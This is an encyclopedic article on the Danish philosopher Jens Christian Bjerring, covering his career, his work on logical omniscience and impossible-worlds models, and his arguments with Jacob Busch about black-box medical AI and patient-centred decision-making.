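# Jens Christian Bjerring: from formal epistemology to the ethics of medical AI

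## Career, collaborators and the move to artificial intelligence

Jens Christian Bjerring is a Danish philosopher and a professor at Aarhus University. He began in formal epistemology, which uses logic and probability theory to study knowledge and belief, and in recent years has written mostly about artificial intelligence, especially its use in medicine. He wrote his best-known paper on that subject, "Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making" (2020), with the philosopher Jacob Busch. The paper concerns a problem that hospitals are starting to face. A machine-learning system may predict disease more accurately than a doctor and yet be a black-box system, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but have no explanation of why one leads to the other. The doctor then cannot give the patient reasons for a recommendation, even though it is worth following.

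By 2024, PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, listed 41 citations of the article. Among Bjerring's other papers, only a 2013 paper on "if" sentences with impossible conditions had more, with 47.

### Copenhagen, Canberra, Aarhus

Bjerring earned his bachelor's (2003) and master's (2005) degrees in philosophy at the University of Copenhagen. In 2006 he moved to the Research School of Social Sciences at the Australian National University in Canberra, where he submitted his doctoral thesis in February 2010 and received the degree that November. He then spent a year as a visiting research fellow with the Social Epistemology Research Group in Copenhagen. Aarhus hired him as a fixed-term lecturer in 2011, and he has worked there since. He became assistant professor in 2013, associate professor in 2019 and professor on 1 March 2025.

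In 2022 he also became director of the research programme at Aarhus's Department of Philosophy and the History of Ideas. His Aarhus University staff page, revised in March 2026, lists him as professor and research programme director.

### The question of the thesis

Bjerring's doctoral thesis, *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces* (2010), starts from the possible-worlds model of knowledge, which the logician Jaakko Hintikka made precise in the 1960s. On this model, the world might be many different ways, and learning something means ruling some of them out. Someone knows a claim when it is true in every possibility left open by what they know.

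Someone who knows the rules of sudoku but hasn't seen a particular puzzle can't tell which solution is the right one. When she looks at the grid, the printed digits rule out every arrangement that conflicts with them. A proper sudoku has exactly one solution, so only one arrangement is left. The model therefore implies that she knows the digit in every square before she starts solving the puzzle.

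Let *W* be the set of all possible worlds and *W*ₐ the part of it that remains open for a person *a*. The person knows a claim *p* exactly when *p* is true at every world in *W*ₐ. If *q* follows logically from *p*, then *q* is true at every possible world where *p* is true. So if *a* knows *p*, then *q* is also true at every world in *W*ₐ, and *a* knows *q*. Truths of logic hold at every world in *W*, so they count as known even to someone who has learned nothing. Knowing or believing everything that follows logically from what one knows or believes is called logical omniscience.

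Nobody is like that. Bjerring's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A competent mathematician can know the axioms of number theory and still have no easy way to derive the theorem. Bjerring writes that he would refuse to stake his laptop on it for a penny in return, although he had excellent evidence from others that it was true. He would accept any bet that paid a penny if his bike was not both red all over and blue all over. The model treats these two truths alike, although he cannot reach the first by his own reasoning and the second is obvious.

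The thesis is about people in this position, whom Bjerring calls non-ideal agents. He asks whether a model made of worlds can describe someone who sees the obvious consequences of what they know but misses the hard ones. A person who knows no logic at all is easy to describe by adding impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic, and letting anything be true at them. Describing someone between that person and a perfect reasoner is harder, and Bjerring concluded that constructions which manage it are "hard, if not impossible to find".

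Much of the framework of Bjerring's thesis came from David Chalmers, whose paper on the space of epistemic possibilities was then unpublished. In his acknowledgements, Bjerring singles out Chalmers, Wolfgang Schwarz and Weng Hong Tang for discussing "basically every sentence and thought" in the thesis. Chalmers cited the thesis when "The nature of epistemic space" was published in 2011, as PhilArchive records. Schwarz and Tang became Bjerring's co-authors.

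### Co-authors

Tang and Bjerring were already giving joint talks in 2008, including one on fragmented minds and logical omniscience. In their paper on that theme, published in 2023, they argue against a defence of the possible-worlds model that derives from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On this defence, a person who seems ignorant of a mathematical truth is instead ignorant of what some sentence expresses, and a mind may hold its information in separate compartments without putting it together.

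With Schwarz, Bjerring turned to the opposite approach, which adds impossible worlds to the model so that it can distinguish more finely between thoughts or sentences. Their paper "Granularity problems" argues that the model would then lose most of the features that made it attractive.

Those two collaborations produced mainly criticism, while Bjerring's work with Mattias Skipper developed alternatives. Skipper completed a doctorate at Aarhus in 2020 and, according to PhilPeople, is now an associate professor at Inland Norway University of Applied Sciences. The two proposed a "dynamic" solution to the problem of logical omniscience and a finer-grained theory of meaning than the standard one. In 2020, they also proposed a version of Bayesianism for non-ideal agents. Bayesianism is the theory that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. It has its own form of the omniscience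 problem because those laws require certainty about every truth of logic.

Three further papers from the epistemological side stand somewhat apart:

- With Jens Ulrik Hansen and Nikolaj Jang Lee Linding Pedersen, he asked in 2014 whether perfectly rational people could fall into pluralistic ignorance, a systematic mismatch in a group between what its members privately believe and how they publicly behave.
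- With Pedersen, he wrote "Extended knowledge overextended?", on whether the idea that knowledge can extend beyond the head, into notebooks and devices, credits people with knowing too much.
- With Lars Bo Gundersen, he defended the sensitivity theory, on which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false, against the charge that it cannot explain how people know that they know things.

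Bjerring has worked with different co-authors on artificial intelligence. Busch co-wrote the 2020 paper and a later one on how algorithms represent a person's identity in statistical terms. Lauritz Munch and Jakob Mainz co-wrote several papers with him about automated decisions, covering the right to an explanation, the value of speed relative to accuracy, the standards medical AI should meet, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. In PhilArchive's list of his papers, none of his co-authors on logical omniscience appears on a paper about AI, and Busch, Munch and Mainz do not appear on any of the formal ones.

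### The turn to artificial intelligence

In 2013 Bjerring began "Models of Resource-Bounded Rational Reasoning", an individual project that continued the work of his thesis, with about $330,000 from the Danish Independent Research Council. The first sign of his interest in machines dates from the same year, when he was also a co-applicant on "As if it were a person", a project on social robots, machines built to interact with people, and how they affect human self-understanding. The Velux Foundation funded it with about $1 million. A second robotics project followed from 2016 to 2021, with about $2.1 million from the Carlsberg Foundation. Robotics hardly appears in his publications, and none of the 21 items on PhilArchive's list is about robots.

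He then turned to algorithms, and spoke about them in public before he published on them. In 2017 he discussed algorithms in society on Danish national radio. In 2018 he lectured to the IT section of Aarhus Municipality on AI in case management, and in 2019 he took part in a public debate on a Hippocratic oath for algorithms. He presented the argument about black-box medicine to the Danish Philosophical Association that same year, and published the paper with Busch in 2020.

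Also in 2020, the Carlsberg Foundation awarded him a personal grant of 3,792,510 kroner, about $625,000, for a project that ran from 2021 to 2025. According to the foundation's grant record, *Algorithmic Decision Making*, people who align their decisions with algorithms may gain accuracy and reliability, but they risk giving up informed decision-making because the algorithms are opaque. One strand of the project concerned "explainable AI", the attempt to build tools that explain how black-box systems work. The record attributes the field's slow progress partly to confusion about which explanations people want from algorithms and which ones algorithms can offer, and the project was to draw on the large philosophical literature on explanation. According to the record, the project did not aim to establish how people ought to handle the trade-off between accuracy and informed decision-making.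 Several of his papers with Munch and Mainz went further and argued directly about what is justified.

Bjerring continued his work in formal epistemology after he began writing about AI. His paper on Bayesianism with Skipper and his paper on medicine with Busch came out in the same year. In 2021 he spoke on black-box medicine at the Technical University of Denmark and on logical omniscience at the University of Barcelona. In 2022 he gave a talk on the limits of understanding machine learning at the first Aarhus Conference on Algorithmic Decision Making, which PhilPeople lists under March, and lectured again on omniscience in Utrecht. His paper with Tang and the first of the papers on responsibility both appeared in 2023. His work has since shifted towards AI. All the talks he lists for 2023 are about AI, and a computer-science bibliography lists new papers under 2025 on the robustness of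 algorithms, their cost-effectiveness and explanations in medical AI.

Bjerring explained his interest in artificial intelligence in an interview for Aarhus University's *Four new professors strengthen and renew philosophical research*, which announced his chair in 2025. He said that it is natural for a philosopher to ask whether a machine could ever truly understand anything, and that the question had always fascinated him. He named John Searle's Chinese Room as a favourite thought experiment. In it, a person in a room who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and produces perfectly good answers without understanding any of them. The rapid progress of the technology deepened his interest, because insights from such thought experiments could now apply to real systems. He also finds it rewarding that philosophy can be of direct use to society and to sciences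 such as medicine.

There is no reason to doubt this account of his motive, but it explains less about what he went on to write. His published papers on AI are about what people should do with machines whose workings they do not understand, and they hardly discuss Searle's question of whether machines understand. He also did not mention logical omniscience in the interview. He described his angle as the effect of AI on human decision-making, ethics and self-understanding, and self-understanding was already in the title of the 2013 robotics project.

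### Advice and public comment

Since 2022 Bjerring has sat on the AI steering group of the Central Denmark Region, the authority that runs the public hospitals in and around Aarhus. A 2025 report on AI in healthcare from the Constructive Institute, a journalism centre in Aarhus, gives an example of the region's AI work in psychiatry, a model that predicts which patients will be admitted involuntarily within six months of discharge. Researchers from the university and the region trained it on the records of more than 50,000 voluntary psychiatric admissions, and it uses 1,800 variables per patient. About 36 of every 100 patients it flagged as high risk were admitted involuntarily within that period, compared with 3 of every 100 it rated low risk.

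Bjerring is one of the report's main experts, and its working definition of medical AI comes from one of his lectures: machine-learning algorithms that search large amounts of medical data for patterns that can improve health outcomes and patients' experiences. He told the institute that AI systems were already helping doctors make faster and more accurate diagnoses, but he spoke mostly about the problems. Medical research has studied men more than women and white people more than black people, so algorithms trained on its data may predict better for men and for white people.

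To explain the black-box problem, Bjerring imagined a system that predicts testicular cancer more accurately than doctors do and recommends removing a healthy man's testicles as a precaution. The man will want to know why, and his doctor may be unable to tell him. Bjerring connected this to Danish law, which entitles patients to understandable information so that they can give informed consent. He said that without a coherent explanation from the system, such consent becomes "difficult, if not impossible". He was guarded about explainable AI as a remedy because its effectiveness in real-world settings is still disputed. In the same year, however, he co-wrote a defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI, which a separate method generates after a black-box system has produced its answer.

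He was similarly cautious about responsibility. A doctor who knows that a system is on average 10 percent more accurate has strong reason to follow it, even when it recommends removing a woman's breast. If the recommendation is wrong, the doctor will in practice be blamed for something they could not have explained, which Bjerring observed is an uncomfortable position. The remark fits an argument he had made with Munch and Mainz in 2023, that because it can be bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, there is some reason to welcome cases where nobody is responsible.

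He doubted that legislation could keep pace with technology, and asked how anyone is supposed to write laws for technologies that nobody yet knows will exist in two years. His example of a possible future technology was a brain implant connected to an AI system, which he had also debated at a Copenhagen festival in 2024. He said that someone might hack the chip, and that society would have to decide who may access the data from a person's brain.

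## Modelling reasoners who are not logically perfect

After his thesis, Bjerring doubted that a model made of worlds could describe someone who draws the easy consequences of what they know but misses the hard ones. In 2013 he proved a theorem to that effect. In 2019 he and Mattias Skipper proposed a different kind of model, which covers what people can work out as well as what they already believe.

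An agent's epistemic space is the set of worlds that may be actual for all the agent knows. In *Problems in Epistemic Space* (2012), Bjerring follows David Chalmers in calling this the agent's strict space, which shrinks as the agent learns. Deep epistemic space contains every world that is open before anyone knows anything. Bjerring takes the framework to be defined by the principle that agents gain information if and only if they rule out worlds.

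Logical omniscience results from the initial choice of worlds. If deep space contains only possible worlds, every truth of logic is true at every world in it. One such truth is that if A is true exactly when B is true and A is false, then B is false. Most people need a moment to see this, and some will doubt it, but the model cannot represent their doubt.

### Adding impossible worlds

The obvious repair is to add impossible worlds to the model. On one common definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds*, possible worlds are ways things could have been and impossible worlds are ways things could not have been. Hintikka suggested in 1975 that some impossible worlds look possible to people with limited powers of reasoning. If someone cannot rule out a world where the sentence about A and B is false, that person does not know that the sentence is true, so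 the model no longer treats them as logically omniscient.

It is harder to decide how far the impossible worlds may depart from logic. Bjerring treats a world as the set of sentences true at it. If any set of sentences counts as a world, then some world contains "it is raining and it is cold" without containing "it is raining". The model would then allow an agent to know that it is raining and cold without knowing that it is raining. Other philosophers require impossible worlds to obey a logic weaker than classical logic. But Bjerring and Skipper point out in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019) that agents then believe everything that follows from their beliefs in the weaker logic, which ordinary people cannot do either.

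The model needs something in between. In a letter to the logician Graham Priest, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he could reason about "subtly impossible situations" but rejected suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, and that he did not understand the distinction between the two. The natural proposal is to keep the subtly impossible worlds and exclude the blatantly impossible ones.

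### The impossibility result

Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), proved that this proposal fails if every world settles every sentence. His theorem is that no space of worlds meets all of these conditions:

- There are impossible worlds.
- There are no partial worlds. (A partial world is one at which, for some sentence, neither it nor its negation is true.)
- There are no blatantly impossible worlds.

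The proof covers propositional logic, the logic of words such as "not", "and" and "if". Bjerring calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent when at most one application of an inference rule is enough to derive both a sentence and its negation from it. An inconsistent set that requires more than one application is subtly inconsistent. A blatantly impossible world is one that contains a blatant inconsistency.

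For example, let *p* be "it is snowing", *q* "the buses have stopped" and *r* "the school is closed". Suppose that *p*, "if *p* then *q*", "if *q* then *r*" and not-*r* are all true at some world. Deriving the contradiction takes two applications of modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and "if A then B" to B. The first yields *q* and the second yields *r*, which contradicts not-*r*. The four sentences are therefore only subtly inconsistent, and a world containing them seems to be the kind the model needs.

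But this world also has to settle whether the buses have stopped. If *q* is true there, then *q* and "if *q* then *r*" yield *r* in one step, which contradicts not-*r*. If not-*q* is true there, then *p* and "if *p* then *q*" yield *q* in one step, which contradicts not-*q*. Either way, the world is blatantly impossible. A longer chain has the same problem. If a chain of fifty conditionals starts with a true sentence and ends with a false one, then somewhere a true sentence is followed by a false one, and the conditional that joins them produces a contradiction in one step.

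Bjerring's general proof rests on a standard fact about propositional logic. A set of sentences is consistent if it satisfies two conditions:

1. It contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation.
2. It contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

An inconsistent world must break one of these conditions. If a world that settles everything breaks condition 1, it contains some sentence along with its negation, so no inference is needed to reach a contradiction. A world can break condition 2 in two ways. It may contain A, "if A then B" and not-B, in which case one step of modus ponens yields a contradiction. Or it may contain the negation of "if A then B" although A is false or B is true there. A rule that infers both A and not-B from that negation then yields a contradiction, also in one step.

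So anyone who removes the worlds with one-step contradictions removes every inconsistent world. Only possible worlds remain, and agents are logically omniscient again.

Bjerring makes some convenient stipulations, such as counting the rule for negated conditionals as a single step, so the one-step standard may look designed to produce his result. He replies that the result would still hold if agents were allowed two steps, or some other small number. This seems right, since the proof needs only the assumption that a minimally competent person can spot a few very simple clashes. He expected similar theorems to hold for stronger logics but did not prove them.

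### Which condition to give up

One way to avoid logical omniscience without impossible worlds is to rely on Stalnaker's appeal to misunderstood sentences and fragmented minds. In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) grant both ideas but argue that omniscience returns within each fragment, so that someone who has a proof's premises and rules in a single fragment also knows its conclusion there, however long the proof is. To avoid this result, Stalnaker's defenders would have to say that the premises and rules of every hard proof are spread across different fragments of a person's mind, which is difficult to believe of a student who has all the axioms on one page and still can't see the theorem.

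In 2013 Bjerring thought that allowing partial worlds was the most promising option. A partial world could contain the four sentences about the snow and leave *q* unsettled, so no single step would produce a contradiction. But he had already found a problem with this approach in his 2012 paper, where he criticised a model that Jago had proposed in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space* (2009). In Jago's model, epistemic space contains only worlds that are not obviously impossible, and what counts as obvious is sometimes indeterminate.

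The partial world has an obvious gap. It contains *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but not *q*, which a competent reasoner can infer in one step. If she rejects every world with a gap of this kind, she rejects every world that is not closed under logic, because any proof of a missing sentence has a first missing line, and that line follows in one step from sentences the world already contains. If she rejects none of them, her space includes a world at which "it is raining and it is cold" is true and everything else is unsettled, even "if it is raining, it is raining", so she would no longer know the most obvious truths of logic. Bjerring concluded that learning by reasoning cannot consist in eliminating worlds.

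In *Granularity problems* (2017), Bjerring and Schwarz add a simpler objection to partial worlds. Someone who is sure that the buses either have or have not stopped will not regard a world that leaves this unsettled as a complete way things might be. But she may be unable to work out the conclusion of a long argument about buses and schools.

In a later reply, Mark Jago accepts that anyone who is not omniscient must miss some trivial consequence of what they know. He calls such a lapse an epistemic oversight, and holds that it is never determinate that a person has made any particular one. Someone who knows the first three sentences about the snow but does not know *r* must have gone wrong at *q* or at *r*, and on Jago's view nobody can correctly say which. He compares this to a row of colour samples that runs gradually from red to orange, where no one can point to the last red sample.

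Bjerring and Skipper reply with the example of an artificial agent that believes *p*₁ and a long chain of conditionals, such as "if *p*₁ then *p*₂" and "if *p*₂ then *p*₃", and can apply modus ponens only once. Only *p*₂ follows trivially from its beliefs. Since the agent is not omniscient, it must be missing a trivial consequence, so it determinately fails to believe *p*₂. The example works for a machine with a fixed limit, but it does less damage to what Jago says about people, because nobody knows exactly how many steps are trivial for a person. Their other main objection does apply to people. If we ask a competent person about something that follows trivially from her beliefs, she says "yes" at once, and saying that it was indeterminate whether she already believed it does not explain her answer.

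### Reasoning as a change of belief

Bjerring and Skipper's own solution treats logical competence as the ability to draw inferences, which does not require already believing their conclusions. Suppose a woman believes that it is snowing, that if it is snowing the buses have stopped, and that if the buses have stopped the school is closed. She has not yet thought about the buses, but when someone asks her about them, she infers that they have stopped. If she already believed every one-step consequence of her beliefs, she would also believe the consequences of those consequences, and so on, until she was logically omniscient.

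The model still counts any inconsistent or incomplete set of sentences as an impossible world, and an agent believes whatever is true at all the worlds open to her. Bjerring and Skipper then add an operator, ⟨*n*⟩, which means "after some *n* steps of logical reasoning". They define an *n*-expansion of an impossible world as an impossible world that contains everything in the original and adds only what follows from it within *n* steps. With B for "the agent believes that", ⟨*n*⟩B*q* is true when every world open to the agent has an *n*-expansion that contains *q*. A possible world already contains all its consequences, so its only expansion is itself.

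In the example, all the worlds open to the woman contain *p* and the two conditionals, but some lack *q* and *r*, so she believes neither. One application of modus ponens adds *q* to each of these worlds, so ⟨1⟩B*q* is true. A second adds *r*, so ⟨2⟩B*r* is true. If she can manage only one step, she can come to believe that the buses have stopped, but may not be able to come to believe that the school is closed.

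The steps add up. If a reasoner would need one step to reach *p* and two to reach "if *p* then *q*", she can believe *q* after four, because the final modus ponens takes one more.

This model drops the 2013 theorem's ban on blatantly impossible worlds and also allows partial worlds. One of the worlds open to the woman may contain not-*r*. When she infers *r*, this world is not removed but replaced with one that contains both *r* and not-*r*, which she would never regard as a way things might be. This fits Bjerring's conclusion that reasoning does not eliminate worlds, but it also exposes the model to an objection that he and Schwarz had made to other uses of impossible worlds, that such worlds are no longer possibilities and are only a roundabout way of listing the sentences someone accepts. The dynamic model describes limited reasoning well, but it gives up much of the original idea that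 knowing something means ruling out ways the world might be. Mai (2024) has since developed a similar logic and compares it with this model.

Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (2020) extends the approach to degrees of belief. Under the laws of probability, if A entails B, a rational person must be at least as confident of B as of A, however hard it is to see the connection. In their version, if B follows from A within *n* steps, the agent can become at least that confident of B by some *n*-step piece of reasoning. Someone who is 70 percent confident that it is raining can reach at least 70 percent confidence that it is raining or snowing in one step. She can also become certain of any truth of logic that she can prove within *n* steps. Because "A and B" can fail at an impossible world that contains both A and B, the usual definition of conditional probability no longer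 works. They replace it with one that still yields Bayes' theorem, which is used to revise degrees of belief in the light of evidence.

Francesco Berto and Jago object in their book *Impossible Worlds* (2019) that the dynamic approach describes what agents can infer, not what they should infer, although rationality is about how people ought to think. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are obliged to do only what they can do, an account of their abilities at least shows the limits of their obligations. They also doubt that a formal theory should specify which inferences to draw, since someone who drew every inference within reach would fill her mind with trivialities. The point about trivialities is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A woman who is about to walk to the bus stop should infer that the buses have stopped, yet she doesn't count as irrational under the model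 if she never does.

### How finely to divide meanings

Impossible worlds are also useful in the theory of meaning. A child can understand and believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without having heard of primes. But "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true at every possible world, so they have the same meaning if a sentence's meaning is the set of possible worlds at which it is true. An impossible world at which 2 + 2 = 4 but there are only finitely many primes would separate them. A distinction between sentences that are true at exactly the same possible worlds is called hyperintensional.

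Counterpossibles, which are "if" sentences about what would have happened if something impossible had been true, also seem to need such distinctions. The standard theory makes them all true, but in "On counterpossibles" (2013) Bjerring contrasts two claims about what would have happened if the philosopher Thomas Hobbes had squared the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that mathematicians of his day would have been surprised, while a parallel claim about sick children in the mountains of Afghanistan does not seem true. Bjerring argued that adding impossible worlds to the standard theory still gives many counterpossibles the wrong truth-value. Skipper, then publishing as Rasmussen, takes up this conclusion in *Counterpossibles and the nature of impossible worlds*.

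In *Granularity problems*, Bjerring and Schwarz warn that impossible worlds can draw too many distinctions in meaning. If every set of sentences is a world, then for any two sentences some world contains one and lacks the other, so no two sentences have the same meaning. "3 < 9" would differ in meaning from "9 > 3", and "it is raining" from the French "il pleut". The theory also loses its simple rules for building complex meanings from simpler ones. At possible worlds, "A and B" is true exactly where A and B are both true. For arbitrary sets of sentences, the only rule left is that "A and B" is true at the worlds that contain that sentence, and a rule of that form would work just as well if "and" meant "or".

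A good theory would therefore divide meanings more finely than possible worlds do, but less finely than sentences do. The logician Gottlob Frege suggested that two sentences have the same content if nobody could take one to be true and the other false. The result of this test depends on who is judging. An algebra student may wonder whether "*x* = ln *y*" and "*y* = *e*ˣ" could differ in truth, while it is obvious to the teacher that they could not.

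Bjerring and Schwarz argue that even for a fixed kind of reasoner, the test cannot define sameness of content. In a long series of equations, each a trivial rearrangement of the one before, a competent person sees at once that any two neighbours are equivalent, but not that the first and last are. By the test, neighbours therefore have the same content, while the first and last differ. But if each equation has the same content as the next, the first must have the same content as the last. As in the impossibility result, many obvious steps add up to something that is not obvious. Bjerring and Schwarz conclude that theorists must either accept contents that are too coarse or too fine and explain away the intuitions that do not fit, or stop assigning contents and study relations between sentences, such as synonymy. Jago's *A Granular Synthesis* still defends a middle ground, a medium-grained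 approach to belief and content that lies between possible-worlds theories and those that use impossible worlds.

Three years after that warning, Bjerring and Skipper published a positive theory in "Hyperintensional semantics: a Fregean approach" (2020). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the theory aims to capture a cognitive notion of meaning like Frege's "sense", roughly the way a sentence presents what it is about. Skipper and Bjerring hold that sets of possible worlds are too coarse for this purpose and that finer-grained alternatives risk drawing too many distinctions.

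The two papers agree about the problem, and they are compatible as long as the later theory is not meant to assign each sentence a single content that matches every judgement a competent but limited person would make about sameness of meaning. The argument from the series of equations rules out any such assignment, whatever contents are made of. The theory can still model one notion of meaning for reasoners of a given ability, or treat sameness of meaning as a relation that may hold between neighbours in a series without holding between its ends.

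## Black-box medicine and the patient as a person

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2020), Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors who follow the most accurate AI systems may have to give up part of what they now regard as good care. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will eventually surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, at least in some areas of medicine.
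2. Practitioners who know of a source that is better than they are in these respects have an epistemic obligation to follow it, other things being equal.
3. Many of the best systems will be black boxes, so nobody will be able to explain their recommendations.
4. Patient-centred medicine requires that patients can learn why they have received a diagnosis or a recommendation.
5. So practitioners who meet their epistemic obligation will fall short of patient-centred medicine.

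They use the term black-box medicine for medical practice in which black-box systems play an essential part in decisions.

### The obligation and the ideal

The second premise rests on a comparison with human experts. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more about such scans and reads them more accurately and reliably. If an AI system is better than the specialist in the same ways, the specialist should defer to the system. Other considerations can override this obligation. Bjerring and Busch mention that doctors may have know-how that nobody can program into a machine, and that patients may have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. They set both possibilities aside.

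Patient-centred medicine, as Bjerring and Busch describe it, combines two ideals. The first is that doctors should treat patients as persons, whose values, beliefs and circumstances affect their health. A man may die of lung cancer because he smoked heavily, and he may have smoked because he was depressed or out of work. The second is that patients should be equal partners in decisions about their care. Doctor and patient should reach a state of "shared information, shared deliberation, and shared mind", a phrase Bjerring and Busch take from the physician Ronald Epstein and his colleagues. The doctor then acts more as a guide than an authority.

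They see no obvious conflict between black-box systems and the first ideal. The systems they have in mind are decision aids, so a doctor can still talk to a patient about what matters to her, and the two can reject a recommendation that clashes with it. Black-box systems do conflict with the second ideal, because a doctor who does not have the reasons behind a recommendation cannot share them with the patient.

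### Why nobody can explain the output

Older AI systems did not have this problem. To build a rule-based expert system, an engineer interviews specialists and writes down what they know as facts and if-then rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then test for meningitis". When the system recommends the test, anyone can trace the rules that led to it, and the explanation makes sense to doctors because the rules came from their own field.

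A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function *f* to the sum:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

The result goes to the units in the next layer, and the last layer produces the answer. The programmers supply many examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to the known ones. No one writes a rule that links symptoms to a disease.

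The formula is easy to understand, but it does not explain any particular answer, because it has the same form in a network that detects skin cancer as in one that identifies birds. Only the weights differ, and there may be millions of them, too many for anyone to make sense of the function. Grouping a patient's characteristics may not help either, because nobody may be able to say what a group represents.

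### Mary's questions

Bjerring and Busch imagine a network that estimates the risk of a highly aggressive breast cancer. It has learned from the records of millions of patients, uses hundreds of variables and is far more accurate than any human expert. Some of the correlations it has found surprise the medical community, and researchers cannot even guess at a biological cause. A doctor examines a patient called Mary and enters the results, and the network puts her risk at 92 percent.

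The doctor accepts the estimate, as he should, and tells Mary. She wants to know why her risk is so high. He can tell her that the network is very reliable and that it has somehow compared her with a vast number of people who share many of her characteristics, but not which characteristics matter or why. Bjerring and Busch doubt that most people would find this answer even minimally informative.

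In a second case, the network also ranks treatments by their likelihood of success. Removing both breasts scores much higher than chemotherapy or hormonal treatment, but Mary strongly prefers hormonal treatment. Her doctor can discuss the side effects of all three with her, but he does not know why hormonal treatment scored so low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary lacks a crucial element of understanding and so cannot make an informed decision.

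The missing reason could change what Mary ought to do, so she may need it even though she already knows her options, their chances of success and their side effects, which is more than many patients know today. Suppose that Z scores badly because many women stop taking the tablets. If Mary is sure that she would keep taking them, she can reasonably discount the score, but not if the reason is that tumours like hers do not respond to hormones. Without knowing the reason, she cannot tell whether to discount the score.

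Bjerring and Busch call these cases extreme and expect many medical systems to be much less opaque. Their general claim is that the more medicine relies on black boxes, the less of the patient-centred ideal it can keep. They do not say whether the accuracy of black boxes or the ideal should take priority. Hospitals might use only transparent systems, hope that explainable AI improves, or relax the ideal for the sake of accuracy.

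They also don't think that evidence-based medicine, which asks doctors to rely on the best available research, avoids the conflict. On a prominent definition, it also requires doctors to bring each patient's values into shared decisions, and black-box systems make that harder even if they take all the research into account.

### How good the systems are

The first premise was a forecast in 2020, and the evidence for it was promising but limited. Bjerring and Busch cite a 2018 study of retinal scans in which a deep-learning system made errors in 5.5 percent of its referral recommendations, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 percent for the two best specialists. In a much smaller study, a machine-learning classifier correctly distinguished returning brain tumours from radiation damage in 12 of 15 cases, while two expert neuroradiologists did so in 7 and 8.

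According to a note in the paper, the gap in the retina result narrowed considerably when the clinicians could also see the patient's history and clinical notes, as they normally do. Bjerring and Busch respond by assuming that future systems will have more information than even expert clinicians. A reviewer of their paper suggested instead that the obligation to rely on AI may be stronger for junior doctors, who may have less information than experienced ones.

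By 2025, AI systems outperformed doctors at some specific tasks. This makes the argument relevant now, but doctors are obliged to defer to the systems only on those tasks. A doctor who ought to accept a system's reading of a scan need not accept its recommendation on whether to operate. A doctor who has important information about a patient that the system lacks also has a reason not to defer to it.

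### Ordinary medicine is opaque too

The philosopher Alex John London had already argued in 2019 that this kind of opacity is not new to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Confident explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later showed they were wrong. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

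Bjerring and Busch reply that in ordinary medicine somebody can usually explain what an individual doctor cannot. A doctor may not understand a new blood test, but the people who developed it do. No such expert exists for a black-box system. Their reply does not cover lithium, because nobody fully understands how it works.

For drugs of that kind, they point out that a doctor can tell a patient about the age, sex and ethnicity of the trial participants, how researchers tested the drug and how large the effect was. But a network's prediction might depend on a mixture of educational level, distance to work, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would mean nothing to anyone.

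This reply is weaker than it looks. Researchers can also test a black-box system on patients, and report who those patients were and how often the system was right. London calls for such tests. Besides, the results of a drug trial do not tell a patient why the drug should work for her in particular, and Mary's question is about her own case.

Bjerring and Busch also argue that black boxes require the patient to trust the system rather than the doctor. Even when nobody understands a treatment, the patient can rely on the doctor who recommends it as a person and an expert. She can't do this when the doctor passes on the output of a black box that neither of them can explain. If she is unlikely to trust the system, the doctor may feel pressed to recommend a worse treatment that she will accept. Neural networks are also harder to trust because some of their mistakes look foolish to people.

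But producing trust is a poor reason to require explanations, as Holm and Ploug (2024) argue against other authors in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*. If producing trust were enough for an explanation to succeed, doctors should mention only the reassuring features of a system, which would be deceptive. Holm and Ploug compare doctors to car mechanics, who should explain a diagnosis when a customer asks but need not involve every customer in working it out. On this view, Mary has a legitimate complaint because she asked, but a patient who would rather leave the matter to her doctor does not. Bjerring and Busch accept that patients differ in how much they want to be involved.

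A better reason to want explanations is that they help doctors notice mistakes. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, discuss a system that rated people with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. Asthma patients had done well in the data only because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, so a doctor who took the rating as a reason for milder treatment would have put them in danger. They add that a doctor who understands a disease can cope with unexpected situations, while a black box may be reliable only in conditions like those in which researchers tested it. This also counts against the second premise, because if nobody can tell when a system has gone wrong, its average accuracy is a weaker reason to follow it in Mary's case.

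### What patients need to know

The fourth premise has attracted the most criticism. In *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) object to the view that AI must be explainable "no matter what", which they call absolute explainability and attribute to Bjerring and Busch, among others. They argue that the standard for AI should be relative to how well doctors explain their own decisions. Doctors often rely on rules of thumb, so demanding a complete explanation only from AI may be a double standard that keeps useful systems out of hospitals.

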